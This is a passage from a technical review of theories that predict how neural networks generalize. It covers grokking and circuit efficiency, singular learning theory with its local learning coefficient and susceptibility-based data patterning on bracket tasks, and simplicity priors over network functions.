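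The theory may also be hard to extend to larger models. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, with many different learning speeds and efficiencies. Varma and colleagues expect a sudden switch only when there are two distinct groups of circuits and no useful circuits in between.

### Grokking without weight decay

The biggest objection is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as in the million-step run that Power and colleagues reported. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, but not that it is wrong. They speculate that gradient descent has a similar bias towards efficient circuits, and that the speed of the switch depends on this bias and weight decay together. This would explain why weaker weight decay slows grokking but doesn't always prevent it.

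The reply has independent support. In 2019, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li showed that gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to increase the normalized margin of a homogeneous network even without weight decay, and a large normalized margin is much the same thing as high efficiency. But the reply doesn't cover every case, because Gromov's networks generalized with squared error and no weight decay, where Lyu and Li's result doesn't apply.

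The reply also fits awkwardly with the third prediction. If training has a second preference, it should matter more as weight decay gets weaker, and the critical size should shift unless both preferences rank the circuits the same way. The almost identical curves suggest that the second preference either was weak over the range tested or ranks the circuits as weight decay does. Nobody has measured the second preference separately in these networks.

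In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan proposed taking a network that has grokked without weight decay and continuing to train it on small subsets of the data. Varma agreed that the theory predicts ungrokking there too, with its own critical size, provided training selects the most efficient circuit. No one seems to have published a test of this.

How much weight decay matters seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in a typical run of their transformer without weight decay, and no sign that the generalizing circuit was forming. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that none of five networks trained with Adam on addition modulo 31 generalized within 15,000 epochs without weight decay, while all those with a moderate amount did. But *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports that a two-layer network trained on 80%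 of the pairs without weight decay reached perfect accuracy on the rest. The failed runs had limited training time, so they may show only that networks generalize slowly without weight decay.

### Rival accounts

Several other theories try to explain the delay without two circuits of different efficiency. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues attribute it to a change from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. It can fit the training examples, but it generalizes badly if those features don't suit the task. In rich training, which comes later, the features themselves change and accuracy on unseen examples rises. This can happen without weight decay, so Kumar and colleagues cover the case that is hardest for Varma and colleagues to explain.

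Lyu and another group of colleagues studied homogeneous networks that start with large weights and have a small amount of weight decay. Early in training, such a network settles near the solution a lazy network would find. Much later, it moves sharply towards a solution with small weights or a large margin. This late stage is close to what Varma and colleagues describe, and the large starting weights provide a reason for the delay, which their account lacks. Varma and colleagues doubt that this reason applies to modular addition, where they expect some other factor to slow the generalizing circuit down.

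These accounts differ more in what they imply about ungrokking. If late training finds the smallest weights that fit the current training set, then shrinking that set can change which weights those are, which would explain a return to memorization. The move from lazy to rich training doesn't obviously explain why a network would lose good features it already has. But Kumar and colleagues set out to explain the delay, so this isn't a failed prediction.

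A third account, from *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto and colleagues, 2025), is based on rounding errors that arise as training keeps making the scores larger. Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits. When the right answer's score exceeds a wrong one's by more than about 17, the wrong one's contribution to the calculation is so small that the computer rounds it away. Once this happens for all the wrong answers, the computed error is zero and the network learns almost nothing more from that example.

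On this view, weight decay helps mainly because it stops the scores from growing until rounding errors dominate. Prieto and colleagues also tested a training rule called ⊥Grad, which removes the part of each step that only scales the weights up or down, and networks trained with it generalized without the usual delay. Rounding errors may explain why so many runs without weight decay get stuck, which weakens the inference that those networks lacked a preference for the efficient circuit. They don't explain the critical dataset size, or why a network that generalizes would go back to memorizing, so this account is better seen as an explanation of one obstacle to generalization than as a full replacement for the circuit-efficiency theory.

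Some of the evidence for circuit efficiency turns out to be cheap. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) describes a solvable linear model that has no separate memorizing and generalizing circuits but still groks. Adding weight decay shortens its delay, much as in modular addition. A delay that shrinks with more weight decay therefore can't tell the theories apart. (Varma called this effect a retrodiction in any case, since Power and colleagues' results had come first.)

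### Later tests of the critical size

There seems to be no direct replication of the ungrokking experiment, but several later studies test parts of the theory. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) trained simplified transformers on modular addition and on IMDB and Yelp reviews. On modular addition, a network trained on the critical amount of data took about 3,500 steps to generalize, and one with plenty of data took about 500. Networks trained on less than the critical amount only memorized. These results fit the theory, but they also fit any theory in which less data makes generalizing slower, because a network that hadn't generalized by the end of the experiment might have done so with more training.

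*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) posed a more serious challenge. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts of the form "A's wife is B" and "B's birthplace is C", and on some of the conclusions that follow from combining two facts, such as "A's wife's birthplace is C". The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps and needed around 50 times as many to draw nearly all the held-out conclusions correctly. When they enlarged the dataset but kept the same ratio of conclusions to basic facts, the delay relative to fitting the training data hardly changed. When they raised the ratio, the network generalized faster. They concluded that generalization depends on the distribution of the data rather than its size.

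Circuit efficiency can account for this if we compare how much each circuit has to store. A memorizing circuit has to store every basic fact and every conclusion. The generalizing circuit that Wang, Yue and colleagues found looks up one fact in its lower layers and a second in its upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of the basic facts. With nine conclusions per basic fact, memorizing takes at least five times as much storage, whether there are a thousand facts or a million. The storage needed to generalize grows with the number of facts, unlike in modular addition, where the rule takes the same amount at any dataset size.

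The explanation is sensible, but it came after the results. It also shows that the critical size isn't a general prediction of the theory. A forecaster needs to know what the generalizing circuit has to store. In this case, the researchers learned that by taking trained networks apart.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with the third prediction. Very small networks were trained on addition modulo 10, with 80% of the pairs as training data. The share of runs that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. Weight decay therefore made a large difference even though the dataset stayed the same size. But Varma and colleagues' claim is about where training ends up, and a weaker penalty may not have had enough time to get there. At a strength of 1.0, the penalty probably stopped the networks from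 learning much, since their best accuracy on unseen pairs averaged 2%. The prediction can only hold for strengths between these extremes.

Timing has been harder to forecast. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) predicts when grokking starts from the point where the time a network takes to memorize equals the time it takes to generalize. In a test with seven strengths of weight decay and six values of p, only 19 of the 42 combinations gave a usable comparison. For those 19, adding this point did not improve a prediction based on p and weight decay alone.

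Weight decay may not need to be on throughout training. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) applied it for only 5,000 of 20,000 steps, on a task that transformers can solve by either reasoning or memorizing. Applying it for the first 5,000 steps gave 15% accuracy on new kinds of input, the same as with none. Applying it for the next 5,000 gave 93%, about as good as leaving it on the whole time. A theory about where training settles under constant weight decay doesn't directly explain this. The result does fit the idea that weight decay can't favor a better circuit until the network has started to form one, and that the network can keep the circuit for some time after weight decay is switched off.

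*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes another way for a network to lose a general rule. Networks trained far beyond grokking became much worse on unseen examples although their training data stayed the same. In one type of network, some weight decay delayed the collapse and made it smaller. A reversal of grokking is therefore not enough to confirm circuit efficiency. The evidence specific to that theory is that the reversal depends on dataset size and not on the strength of weight decay.

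The other study looks at language models during pretraining, when they learn from a large body of text. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that a model can learn a rule and later lose it while the mix of text stays constant. How often the text supports the rule predicts whether the rule will survive. Varma and colleagues' theory would roughly predict this, since a rule with few examples saves little weight compared with memorizing them, but the paper attributes the loss to competition from more frequent patterns. Removing supporting text destroyed a rule, and adding back up to three times the original amount never restored the behavior. If efficiency alone decided which circuit survives, the rule should have returned once it had enough support, at least with enough further training.

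## Singular learning theory and the choice between two bracket-checking rules

Varma and colleagues rank circuits by how much weight they need. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, ranks solutions by how precisely the weights have to be set, and counts a solution as simple if its weights can vary a lot before the network gets noticeably worse. The theory includes a formula for which of two solutions is more probable after a given amount of data, which a forecaster needs when two rules fit the same training examples. However, the formula describes Bayesian inference, so applying it to ordinary training requires the unproven assumption that gradient descent and Bayesian inference favor similar solutions.

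### Measuring simplicity by volume

Suppose a network's loss (its average error on the data) is at a local minimum, so no small change to the weights lowers it. The nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of this minimum fill a region with a certain volume. Halving ε shrinks the region. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures by how much:

λ = −log₂ [volume(ε/2) / volume(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to zero.

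If halving ε also halves the volume, λ is 1. A network with only two weights, x and y, is enough to show how λ can vary:

| Loss near the minimum | Region with loss below ε | Volume grows as | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | a disc | ε | 1 |
| x² | a strip | √ε | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | a wider strip | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In the first row, both weights have to stay near zero to keep the loss low. In the second, y has no effect on the loss. In the third, the loss is also so flat around zero that x can move further before the loss rises much. Standard statistical models behave like the first row, and their λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks, many changes to the weights barely affect the outputs, so λ can be much smaller. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the best. The shape of the loss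 depends on the data, so the same weights can have a different λ on a different dataset.

### When a more complex solution wins

Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability distribution over the weights and updates it on n training examples. The free energy of a solution is minus the logarithm of the probability that the solution and its neighborhood end up with, apart from a constant that is the same for all solutions. Lower free energy therefore means higher probability. For large n, it is approximately

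nL + λ log n,

where L is the solution's loss and the logarithm is natural. The loss is multiplied by n and the complexity only by log n, which grows much more slowly. A simple but less accurate solution can therefore be more probable at first and lose to a complex, accurate one later.

For example, suppose solution A has λ = 20, solution B has λ = 50, and A's loss is higher by 0.01. A's loss term is then larger by 0.01n, and B's complexity term is larger by 30 log n.

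| Training examples | A's extra cost | B's extra cost | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 207 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 276 | A |
| 31,000 | 310 | 310 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 345 | B |

The change is abrupt because these free energies are negative logarithms of probabilities. About 500 examples before the crossover, A is 90 times as probable as B, and 500 examples after it, B is 90 times as probable as A. But the formula leaves out smaller terms that can move the crossover a long way. If they added 50 to B's free energy, the crossover would come at about 36,500 examples. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting which solution replaces which than when the replacement happens.

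If the two losses are equal, only λ matters, and the formula favors the solution with the lower λ at every n.

Researchers can't calculate these volumes directly for a transformer, so they estimate λ by sampling. The sampler starts at the trained weights and takes noisy gradient steps, with a pull back towards the start. The estimate is proportional to how far the average loss rises. The researcher must choose the step size, the strength of the pull and a temperature that controls how far the sampler strays. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) chose these settings by checking that the loss leveled off and that independent runs agreed. They say they did not systematically test how much other settings would change their results.

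### A general solution that appears and then fades

In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues applied the theory to the toy model of superposition, a small network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had introduced the year before. During training, the network switches between ways of encoding its inputs. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result as showing that these switches are consistent with Bayesian inference, which is a weaker claim than saying the theory forecast them.

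In their own study, from January 2025, Carroll and colleagues examined transformers that learn to fit straight-line relationships. Each sequence contains 16 pairs of x and y. Apart from some noise, a hidden list of eight numbers, called the task, determines each y from its x. The transformer has to predict each y from the pairs before it. The tasks come from a fixed set of M.

Two methods do this well. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, works for any task, including those outside the set of M training tasks. A specialized method works out which of the M tasks the sequence probably uses, so it has to store all of them. For any finite M, it has lower loss on the training distribution than ridge regression, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

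Allan Raventós and colleagues had shown in 2023 that trained transformers approximate one method or the other depending on M. In 2024, Madhur Panwar and colleagues reported that for intermediate M, transformers approach the general method first and then abandon it. The formula offers an explanation with three cases:

- With few tasks, the specialized solution should have both a lower loss and a lower LLC, so training should go straight to it.
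- With an intermediate number, it should have a lower loss but a higher LLC, so training should approach the general solution before switching.
- With many tasks, its advantage in loss should be so small, and its LLC so high, that training never gets to the switch.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers on between 1 and 32,768 tasks, and also on unlimited tasks. Transformers trained on up to 128 tasks ended with the specialized method, though those trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached the general method first. Transformers trained on 362 or more tasks ended with the general method.

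The loss can be calculated from formulas for the two methods, without looking at trained networks. The LLC depends on the architecture, so Carroll and colleagues had to estimate it from trained transformers. As they expected, the specialized solution's LLC rose with M and overtook the general solution's at about the point where the detour appeared. It then leveled off above 32 tasks, which they did not expect. They suggest this may be because the transformers approximated the specialized method incompletely.

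The detour was already known, so explaining it is accommodation. The claim about the LLC could have been wrong, since the specialized solution might have turned out to be simpler at every M. But the theory did not predict when any transformer would switch. It also implies that the general solution should eventually be replaced by the specialized one for every finite M, but above the threshold this never happened during training. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the training was too short or the Bayesian picture is wrong for those values of M.

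Grokking is harder to explain with the formula because the network moves to a simpler solution that fits the training data equally well, and Bayesian inference would, to a first approximation, have preferred that solution from the start. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms this approximation neglects could describe such a move, but this is not yet a prediction.

A similar shift occurs when a small transformer learns to sort lists. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer network with two attention heads (the parts that pass information between positions). The heads first handled overlapping ranges of numbers, then divided the numbers between them, and both the loss and the LLC fell. This happened with or without weight decay, so other factors can also lead a network towards a simpler solution. But if the later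 arrangement has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the formula doesn't explain why training passed through the earlier one.

### Two rules for the same brackets

The cleanest test of the theory would use two rules that fit the training data equally well and differ only on other inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built such a task from strings of brackets. The string `(())` is properly nested, but `())(` isn't, even though it also has two brackets of each kind, because its third bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match.

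They trained transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correct or incorrect. The correct strings were properly nested, and the incorrect ones in the training data all had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so strings like `())(` were left out. A network could therefore get every training string right by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts.

The excluded strings show which rule a network has learned, because the nesting rule rejects all of them and the equal-count rule accepts them all. The researchers tested each network on 1,000 of these strings and called the share it rejected its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is 100% for the nesting rule and zero for the equal-count rule.

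They trained 270 networks, varying the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer, the strength of weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds used in training, but their OOD accuracy ranged from zero to 100%. Sixty-six accepted every excluded string, including 61 of the 90 one-layer networks. Twenty-eight, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90% of the excluded strings, and only three of those rejected all of them.

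A forecaster choosing between the two intended rules would also have missed a third rule. Eighteen one-layer networks accepted the excluded strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They can't have used this rule on the training strings, because it misclassifies half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit that was useful early in training, and that the networks later learned to override it, but only on familiar kinds of string.

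Depth had a large effect on which rule a network learned, while the number of attention heads made no significant difference. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, two-layer networks tended towards it, and three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay pushed one- and three-layer networks towards the equal-count rule but two-layer networks towards the nesting rule. If weight decay favors whichever rule is simpler for the network, then the simpler rule depends on the architecture and can't be identified from a description of the two rules alone. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or only the data order moved OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

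### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues then tested whether they could tell which rule a trained network had learned without showing it any excluded strings. They looked at how each attention head spread its attention over the string just before the network gave its answer. A position is a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. Some heads gave more attention to violations than to other positions on at least 80% of the relevant strings, or less attention on at least 80% of them. The researchers called these heads hierarchical and predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

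Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the excluded strings. But a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head, so having one indicated how a network would treat these strings much more reliably than lacking one did.

A stricter test measured how well different kinds of information could rank networks that were not used to fit the predictor. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

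| Information used | Random networks held out | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If the forecaster has already seen networks trained with the same settings, the settings alone are the best predictor. The first column also includes one-layer networks, which are easy to predict because they have no hierarchical heads and never learn the nesting rule. The attention patterns become useful when the settings are new, but a score of 0.73 is far from reliable. The general statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical head, even though they don't measure nesting.

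The same approach did less well on English questions. Li and colleagues examined 79 transformers trained to turn statements into questions. The training data fit both a rule about word order and a rule about sentence structure. They predicted that networks with a certain attention head would follow the structural rule, and 76% of those networks did. However, the reported figures imply that about 67% of all the networks followed it, so predicting the structural rule for every network would have been almost as accurate.

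Even a correct prediction of behavior left the mechanism uncertain. To find out what the bracket heads did, Li and colleagues made all of a network's attention uniform. In networks with one type of hierarchical head, OOD accuracy fell, as expected if the head helps check nesting. In networks with the other type, OOD accuracy rose, which means the head had been interfering with the nesting rule even though it indicated that rule's presence. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so testing only those strings would have revealed little about either type.

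This method forecasts what a finished network will do on unfamiliar inputs, but it can't forecast which network will result from training. Singular learning theory should be able to help with that.

### Choosing data to favor one rule

In January 2026, Wang and Murfet altered the training data to try to change the proportion of networks that learn each bracket rule. Both rules fit the data, so the formula favors the one with the lower LLC. Adding strings that raise one rule's LLC should therefore push training towards the other.

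To find such strings, they used susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how much an average over the Bayesian posterior changes when one training example gets slightly more weight. For a solution with weights w*, the susceptibility to an example x is

χ(x) = −Cov[L(w) − L(w*), ℓ(x, w) − L(w)],

where L is the loss on all the data, ℓ(x, w) is the loss on x alone, and the covariance is over weights w that the sampler visits near w*. Wang and Murfet interpret a high value as meaning that more weight on x will raise the solution's LLC.

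With many examples and several quantities to control, the susceptibilities form a matrix, and inverting it gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the network. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. If there are two rules and their susceptibilities are uncorrelated and similar in size, each string's weight should change in proportion to the difference between its susceptibilities for equal-count and nesting.

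In practice, they did the following.

1. They took 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, all with two or three layers, and measured each network's susceptibility to 1,024 training strings.
2. They averaged the results for the three networks with the highest OOD accuracy (about 91%) and for the three with the lowest (11% or less), and looked for strings with a large gap between the two averages.
3. They described these strings in words. "Almost nested" strings would be properly nested without two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening ones.
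4. They generated over 18,000 new strings of each type and made two new datasets, replacing some of the original incorrect strings with several copies of the new ones.
5. They trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

Both rules reject all the added strings, so these strings give a network no evidence about which rule is intended. The forecast was that adding almost-nested strings would favor the equal-count rule and adding almost-equal strings would favor the nesting rule.

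Parts of the procedure were left to Wang and Murfet's judgment. They chose the 30 networks partly because the sampler was stable on them, so the method may work less well on others. For the almost-equal type, they left out the correct strings because these were hard to describe, even though their gaps were about as large as those of the incorrect strings.

### The right shifts, but not always for the right reason

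| Training data | Mean OOD accuracy | LLC of nesting networks | LLC of equal-count networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | | |
| With almost-nested strings | 0.004 | rose substantially | hardly changed |
| With almost-equal strings | 0.497 | fell a lot | fell less |

On the almost-nested data, all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule. The LLC also changed as intended. (Wang and Murfet measured it on 15 of the original networks, using each dataset in turn.)

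On the almost-equal data, more networks learned the nesting rule, as forecast, but the effect was weaker. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to how rare each type of string is. About 500 of every 100,000 random strings are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal, so the original data already contained more almost-equal strings. The added strings were supposed to raise the LLC for equal-count networks, but it fell for both kinds of network. It fell more for nesting networks, so the difference between the two still moved in favor of nesting.

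Wang and Murfet suggest that the method failed here because it assumes tiny changes to the data, and theirs were large. A more basic reason may be that the susceptibility follows the average loss on the original data, while the LLC on a new dataset depends on the new loss. These can move differently even when the change is tiny. If the loss is a simple parabola, for instance, making it steeper leaves λ at 1/2 but keeps the sampled weights closer to the minimum, which lowers their average loss on the original data. The LLC is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, and the measured networks had been trained on the original data, so their weights may not be at a minimum for the new data.

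The experiment forecast behavior well. The retrained networks were new, the forecast gave the direction of the shift for each dataset, and a shift the other way would have refuted it. The theory's explanation for the shift was right for one dataset and wrong for the other.

The forecast also depended on Li and colleagues having already found both rules, and Wang and Murfet needed trained examples of each before they could measure anything. They could not have used the method to predict from the task alone that networks would learn these two rules, or that some one-layer networks would learn a third. They also did not forecast how many networks would switch.

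Those proportions would be hard to explain with the formula anyway. When two solutions have equal loss, the odds between them are n raised to the power of the difference in their LLCs. With the 200,000 different strings in the original training set, a difference of 1 would give odds of 200,000 to 1. An average OOD accuracy of 0.310 suggests a mixture of roughly two to one, which would require the LLCs to differ by only about 0.06, unless the neglected terms happened to cancel a larger difference. It seems more likely that the starting weights and data order determine which rule a network learns, and that the LLC affects the odds less than the formula implies.

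### Would example difficulty have predicted the same shifts?

A simpler theory is that training favors whichever rule finds the added strings easier. Consider two strings that each have three opening and five closing brackets:

| Type | String | Positions where closing brackets are ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nested | `(()())))` | 2 of 8 |
| Almost equal | `))()))((` | 8 of 8 |

These strings should be equally hard for a network that only compares the counts, since the counts differ by just two in both. The first should be harder for a network that checks nesting, because nothing is wrong until the last two brackets, whereas the second is wrong from the start. On this view, almost-nested strings are hard for both rules, and almost-equal strings are hard only for equal-count. Adding almost-equal strings should then favor nesting, as it did. The effect of adding almost-nested strings depends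 on which rule they are harder for. If that is the nesting rule, as seems likely, adding them should shift training towards equal-count, as it also did.

How hard the data are for each rule may even explain why the local learning coefficient moved unexpectedly. Wang and Murfet say they inadvertently made the data easy for the nesting rule instead of hard for the equal-count rule.

This reasoning is easy once the results are known, though. Someone could equally have argued that practice on near misses would teach a network to check nesting more carefully, and that prediction would have been wrong for the almost-nested data. To compare the theories fairly, researchers would have to fix a measure of difficulty in advance, such as the average loss of nesting networks on each string minus that of equal-count networks. They could then select strings by this measure, retrain, and see whether susceptibilities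 do any better. Wang and Murfet didn't make this comparison, although they could have calculated the losses from the networks they already had.

Singular learning theory also takes difficulty into account, because the free energy includes the loss. Wang and Murfet assume that both rules have zero loss on the training data, but real networks only approximate the rules. With 200,000 examples, an extra loss of 0.001 raises the free energy by about as much as an extra 16 in the LLC. If nesting networks were even slightly worse on almost-nested strings, the loss could explain much of the shift without any change in complexity.

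### Retraining with more or less repetition

Wang and Murfet also tested patterning on a small language model with two layers and 16 attention heads. Such models usually develop an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or word fragment) and predicts that the same token will follow it as before. Earlier work had found that one component of the susceptibility matrix links this circuit to repeated sequences in the text. Wang and Murfet used that component to score every token in the training text, then changed how much the tokens with the strongest scores counted in training.

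They trained four models at each of four weightings of these fragments. The circuit almost never formed when the fragments had zero weight, and it formed earlier when they had two or four times their normal weight. Models with the fourfold weighting often had three induction heads, compared with one or two at the normal weighting.

These results match the forecast, but someone who knew what the circuit does would probably have made the same forecast without susceptibilities. A circuit that continues repeated sequences is unlikely to form if training doesn't reward the model for predicting those sequences. Using susceptibilities to find the repetitions also took about 500 times the computation needed to train the model. Susceptibilities could be more useful for circuits whose purpose nobody knows, but this experiment used one that Catherine Olsson and colleagues had described in 2022.

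A later experiment does compare susceptibilities with simpler measures. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer to generate 16 × 16 grids in which each site is either occupied or empty and a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. They made the training grids by filling each site with probability h and keeping only the grids that had such a path. They call a site critical if leaving it empty would make a path impossible.

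The susceptibility at critical sites was highest for small h, so Hitchcock and colleagues predicted that sparser grids would make it easier to learn about paths. They retrained the transformer on data weighted towards small or large h, and it learned to complete paths faster from the sparser grids. Their prediction was about the speed of learning, not which algorithm the network would use.

The ordinary loss would not have led to the same choice of data, because it neither rose nor fell steadily with h. The gradient's size was too noisy to help. A third measure worked better. It was how much a training step on grids with a given h would also reduce the error at critical sites. This measure ranked the values of h consistently, but less cleanly than the susceptibility did, and it changed sign twice while the network was learning about paths.

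This is some evidence that susceptibilities can be more informative than difficulty, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The susceptibility that succeeded covered only the critical sites, while the loss covered the whole grid. The whole-grid susceptibility followed a different pattern, which Hitchcock and colleagues interpret as reflecting how well the network is calibrated for different values of h. Much of the advantage may therefore come from knowing which sites to look at, and measuring the loss at the critical sites alone would be a better test. A person might also have guessed the answer without any measurements, because a path has fewer alternative routes when few sites are occupied, so more of its sites are likely to be critical.

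## Simplicity priors and what networks do on unseen inputs

Singular learning theory can compare two solutions only after someone has found and trained examples of each. A theorist could start earlier with a simplicity prior, a probability distribution over functions or programs that favors those with short descriptions. If training roughly follows such a prior, a forecaster can find the simplest function that fits the training data and use its outputs to predict the network's on unseen inputs.

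### Random weights favor simple functions

The idea that networks have such a prior comes from looking at them before training. Take a single neuron with two inputs, each +1 or −1, that answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four possible inputs. If w₁, w₂ and b are independent draws from the same bell curve centered on zero, geometry gives the probability of each:

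| Function | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes, always no | 2 | 10.8% |
| Copy or reverse one input | 4 | 10.8% |
| AND, OR and their variants | 8 | 4.4% |
| XOR and its opposite | 2 | 0 |

A constant answer only requires b to outweigh the other two numbers together. AND requires a balance in which no number outweighs the other two, so fewer weight settings produce it. (A single neuron can't compute XOR with any weights, so the zero isn't evidence of a bias.)

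Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a larger network, which had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, nearly all of which the network can compute. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common one therefore had a probability of about 1.1%, which is 4 × 10³⁶ times what it would be if all functions were equally likely.

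To measure complexity, they wrote each function's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and applied Lempel-Ziv compression, which breaks a string into pieces and saves space when pieces recur. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. This agrees with a bound that Kamaludin Dingle and colleagues had derived for a wide class of input-output maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that produces f, and a and b don't depend on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest probability a function can have. Such bounds hold because anyone who knows the network can list its functions from most to least common and then pick out a common one with few bits. A function with probability 1/1,000 needs about ten bits. So a common function must have a short description if the network itself is easy to describe.

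The bound only sets an upper limit on each function's probability, so simple functions could still be rare, and it would hold even if every function were equally likely. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that networks are biased, so the evidence for the bias comes from the sampling. Greg Yang and Hadi Salman found that the bias fades in deep networks with tanh activations when the random weights are large.

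### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

A prior over untrained networks matters for forecasting only if training follows it. The use of singular learning theory on the bracket rules relied on the same assumption, and *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of it directly. For each function f, the paper compared the probability that gradient descent ends at f after training on a set S with the probability of getting f by drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that fit S. Among functions that fit S, the second probability is proportional to the prior P(f).

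In the main experiment, a network learned from 10,000 MNIST training images to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. The researchers defined a function as the network's answers on 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible. They trained the network a million times with gradient descent. Random draws would almost never fit 10,000 images, so for the second probability they took a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches an infinitely wide random network.

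The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of gradient descent's probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. The two probabilities for a function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test errors were also close, at 1.88% and 1.61%. Other datasets, architectures and versions of gradient descent gave broadly similar results.

The match is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also report that errors on different images are roughly independent. Suppose a network always gets 95 images right and sometimes gets the other five wrong. Only 32 functions can occur, and if the errors are independent, the five error rates determine the probability of each function. Two methods with similar error rates on each image will therefore produce each function with similar probability, even if they have little else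 in common.

When the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels, the agreement broke down. The functions both methods found still covered 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the trained networks' probability. The trained networks' average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for the Bayesian samples. The paper's explanation is that the prior dominates only when it strongly favors a few functions, and that otherwise the details of training matter more. Even on clean data, increasing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

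The comparison also involves a choice that affects the answer. Valle Pérez and colleagues had run a similar test on their seven-input network, and the agreement was significantly worse when they assumed a smaller spread for the random weights. (Ordinary gradient descent didn't reach zero error on that task, so they used two variants of it.)

The test images were of the same kind as the training images, which is the largest gap for forecasting behavior on unseen inputs. The excluded bracket strings would be a harder test. Networks with nearly perfect ordinary accuracy gave opposite answers on them, and nobody can infer the odds of each answer from the MNIST results.

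### Simple in which language?

Even if gradient descent followed a simplicity prior exactly, a forecaster would still need to know which functions are simple, and that depends on how one describes them.

Parity on seven inputs, which is yes when an odd number of the inputs are 1, is simple by some measures and complex by others. A short program can compute it by counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd. But one measure that Valle Pérez and colleagues tried is the size of the smallest formula that joins groups of ANDs with ORs, and by that measure parity is about as complex as a function can be, because it needs 64 groups of seven inputs each. Its Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which the 128 input combinations are listed. In numerical order, parity gives an irregular-looking string. If all the combinations with an even number of ones come first, it gives 64 zeros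 followed by 64 ones, which is nearly as simple as a string can get.

A standard theorem limits this problem. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. The constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but a seven-input function never needs much more than 128 bits, and a translator could easily take more than that.

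Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their different complexity measures all correlated with probability. They take this as a sign of robustness, and it is one for the broad claim that common functions tend to be simple. But a forecaster usually has a narrower question, such as which of two rules a network will learn, and two correlated measures can disagree about which rule is simpler. If the theorist picks the measure after seeing what the network learned, the claim that it learned the simpler rule can't fail, so only cases where someone fixed the measure first can test that claim.

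### The minimum-degree rule

One measure that predates neural networks is the degree of a Boolean function. If each input is +1 or −1, any function is a sum of products of the inputs, each with a coefficient. The majority vote of three people, for instance, is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

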